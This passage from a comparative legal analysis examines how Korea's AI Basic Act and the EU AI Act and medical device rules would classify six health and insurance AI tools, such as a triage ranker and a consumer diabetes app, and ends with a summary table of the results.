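DeepCARS is probably not high-impact in Korea, because MSIT has given so much weight to human involvement. Confidence in this classification is low because the possible harm is death within hours. A version that changed a patient's treatment without waiting for staff would probably be high-impact, and the present version might be too if MSIT gives human review less weight in its new guideline.

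In the EU, the score is high-risk under Article 6(1), and confidence in this classification is again high. The score would not be high-risk if a hospital built it for its own use.

For this tool, the two laws differ mainly in what they require of the hospital. The response team in the 2026 trial worked from 07:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, and Park and colleagues note that each hospital can adjust the alert threshold. An EU hospital whose team kept the same hours would also have to give trained staff the authority and support to oversee the tool at other times, such as a Sunday night, and would have to follow VUNO's instructions when changing the threshold. The AI Basic Act imposes neither duty on a Korean hospital.

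### Ranking emergency patients by urgency

Suppose the software ranks a 70-year-old man with jaw pain and slightly low blood pressure fourteenth in the queue, and he waits two hours while having a heart attack. Whether a nurse assesses him before the software ranks him matters a great deal to how the software is classified in Korea, but hardly at all in the EU.

A tool that ranks patients by urgency from their symptoms and measurements is probably a medical device. In the EU, it would most likely be class IIb, because its ranking drives the care of patients who may be critically ill. In Korea, MFDS would probably put it in class 2 or 3.

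Whether the tool is high-impact in Korea probably depends on how nurses use the ranking. If they assess every patient first and use the ranking as a second opinion, MSIT would probably not regard the tool as high-impact. If the ranking alone sets the order, the tool resembles the applicant-ranking software in Lee Keun-woo's column. Even if nurses can reorder the queue, on a crowded night they may not look at a patient far down the list until the software moves that patient up. In that case the tool is better read as high-impact, but confidence is low because MSIT has said it prefers a narrow category.

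Of the six tools, the triage tool has the most secure EU classification. It is high-risk under Article 6(1) as a device, and Annex III would make it high-risk even if it were not one. It remains high-risk however closely nurses supervise it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* lists the degree of autonomy among the factors that determine how the EU classifies medical AI, but autonomy may affect a tool's device class without changing this result. The result would reverse only if the tool did a different job, such as forecasting how many patients will arrive so that the hospital can plan its staffing.

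If Annex III applies alongside Article 6(1), as seems likely, the man with jaw pain would have a right in a public EU hospital to be told about the software and to receive an explanation. Korea's AI Basic Act would not require anyone to tell him about it.

### Predicting illness to set insurance premiums

An insurer's model is not a medical device in either jurisdiction, even if it predicts the same diseases as a doctor's software, because its purpose is to price a contract, not to help the applicant medically. It therefore counts as high-impact AI in Korea or high-risk AI in the EU only if it falls under that law's list of sensitive uses.

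Imagine that the insurer uses the model's five-year estimate of serious illness in the following way. The bands are invented.

| Predicted risk | Insurer's decision | Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | Standard premium | Weak case for high-impact | High-risk |
| 6% to 15% | Premium 40% higher | Uncertain | High-risk |
| Above 15% | No cover | Probably high-impact, if the Act covers insurance | High-risk |

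The law classifies the system rather than each decision, so the Korean column shows only how strong the argument would be if the insurer used the model for that band alone. Because the model can refuse people, it has to be judged on those refusals, which make it more likely than not to be high-impact. Confidence in this classification is low because lawyers have not settled whether the Act covers insurance.

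The Korean result could change if MSIT's new guideline named underwriting as an example, because that would remove the main doubt. An insurer that built the model itself could still argue that it does not provide AI, but the supplier of a purchased model could hardly make that argument.

In the EU, the model is high-risk under point 5(c) of Annex III (high confidence), and it doesn't qualify for the exemption because it profiles people. It would not be high-risk if the insurer used it only to forecast total payouts for next year, without assessing or pricing anyone's cover.

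The two laws differ most on the assessment of effects on people's rights. An insurer in Paris must do this assessment before it first uses the model. It might find, for example, that the model rejects many people who had depression ten years ago and have been well since. For an insurer in Seoul, the assessment is optional in practice, even if Korea's Act applies.

### A hospital's own readmission model

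This model has only been used in the hospital that built it, and its classification depends more on how staff use its score than on how it works. The software has a medical purpose, and is probably a medical device under EU law, if nurses use a patient's score to decide who needs an early check-up, but probably isn't a device if managers add up the scores to estimate how many beds they will need next month. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* likewise warns against automatically putting administrative and diagnostic software in the same category.

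The model is not high-risk under EU law in either use. In the first, it qualifies for the exemption for devices that hospitals make for themselves, and in the second, it is not a device. Annex III also lists neither follow-up care nor bed planning. Confidence is moderate because the hospital has to keep meeting the exemption's conditions.

If the hospital lost that exemption, for example by sharing the model with a separate hospital, the model would probably be in class IIa and need assessment by a notified body. If a public hospital used the score to decide who is eligible for a home-nursing programme, the model would be high-risk under Annex III even with the exemption.

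In Korea, the model is probably not high-impact when staff use it only to plan follow-up. A patient with a wrongly low score may miss a phone call but can still contact a doctor. Confidence in this classification is moderate. The model could become high-impact if doctors used the score to choose whom to send home that day, because a wrong score might then send home a patient with a developing infection.

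Even then, the hospital might have no duties under the AI Basic Act, because it could argue that it provides treatment and not AI.

Neither AI law puts its strict duties on this model, so the biggest difference in duties comes from device law. If the model is a device, the EU hospital must meet the conditions for in-house devices, including the published declaration. Korea's AI Basic Act has no equivalent.

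### A diabetes app with no doctor involved

The user enters their age, weight, diet and family history. The app combines this information with data from a smartwatch and displays how likely the user is to develop diabetes. Nobody with medical training sees the result.

This app predicts a disease in a particular person, which is a medical purpose under the MDR. *From Bench to Bedside*, a study of how to govern health AI, considers wellness apps unlikely to fall within the AI Act, which is reasonable for a step counter but not for this app. The Asia Business Daily's *Mediwale's DrNoon Approved as 'Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Medical Device'* reports that DrNoon, a comparable product that predicts cardiovascular risk from images of the retina, obtained MDR certification in May 2026. That certification supports treating risk prediction as a medical purpose, but it does not determine the app's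 class because the two products use very different data.

The app is probably in class IIa, like the EU guidance's example of software that assesses arterial stiffness to help prevent illness. It is therefore high-risk under Article 6(1). Confidence in this classification is moderate to high. The maker could avoid it by removing every claim about diabetes and showing only an activity score, or by replacing the model with the fixed scoring rules of a published questionnaire. Software that applies such fixed rules probably would not be an AI system.

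The app is harder to classify in Korea, because it isn't clear that an app giving risk estimates only to consumers is a device there. The maker could start with a flowchart that MFDS issued in May 2025, which, according to Shin & Kim, helps companies decide whether an AI product is a digital medical device. If the app is one, class 2 seems likely. If it isn't, it might be a health support device or fall outside the Digital Medical Products Act.

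Either way, the app is probably not high-impact under Korean law (moderate confidence). Suppose 10,000 people use it, 400 of them will develop diabetes within five years, and it tells 100 of those 400 that their risk is low. The error is common and no doctor is there to catch it, which both favor a high-impact classification. But type 2 diabetes usually develops over years, and a routine blood test can reveal it later, so the harm is much less severe than from a missed cardiac arrest. If the app started telling people with diabetes how much insulin to take, a mistake could kill someone within hours, and the app would almost certainly be high-impact.

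The largest difference for the maker is the outside review required before launch. In the EU, a notified body would have to assess the app, including its training data and its design for users without medical knowledge. In Korea, MFDS would review the app only if it counts as a medical device, and the AI Basic Act would not require an outside review even if the app were high-impact.

The EU rules also have a gap. MDCG points out that someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. The manufacturer and the hospital share the work of watching for errors in the chest X-ray tool. Someone using the diabetes app at home has no such duty, and no hospital is involved to take it on, so the manufacturer must find out for itself whether the app fails a particular group of users.

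### The six results

The device classes in the table are estimates except for INSIGHT CXR, and the level of confidence is in brackets.

| Tool | Device class in the EU and Korea | High-impact in Korea? | High-risk in the EU? | Duty that differs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray tool (INSIGHT CXR) | IIa; 2 | Probably not (moderate) | Yes, Article 6(1) (high) | Checks on training data |
| Ward warning score (DeepCARS) | IIb; 2 or 3 | Probably not (low) | Yes, Article 6(1) (high) | Hospital oversight and monitoring |
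| Emergency triage tool | IIb; 2 or 3 | Uncertain; more likely if the ranking alone sets the order (low) | Yes, Article 6(1) and probably Annex III (high) | Notice and explanation for patients |
| Insurer's illness model | Not a device in either | More likely than not, if it can refuse cover (low) | Yes, Annex III (high) | Assessment of effects on rights |
| Hospital's own readmission model | In-house device or not a device; unclear in Korea | Probably not (moderate) | No (moderate) | Published declaration under device law |
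| Consumer diabetes app | IIa; 2 if it is a device | Probably not (moderate) | Yes, Article 6(1) (moderate to high) | Outside assessment before launch |
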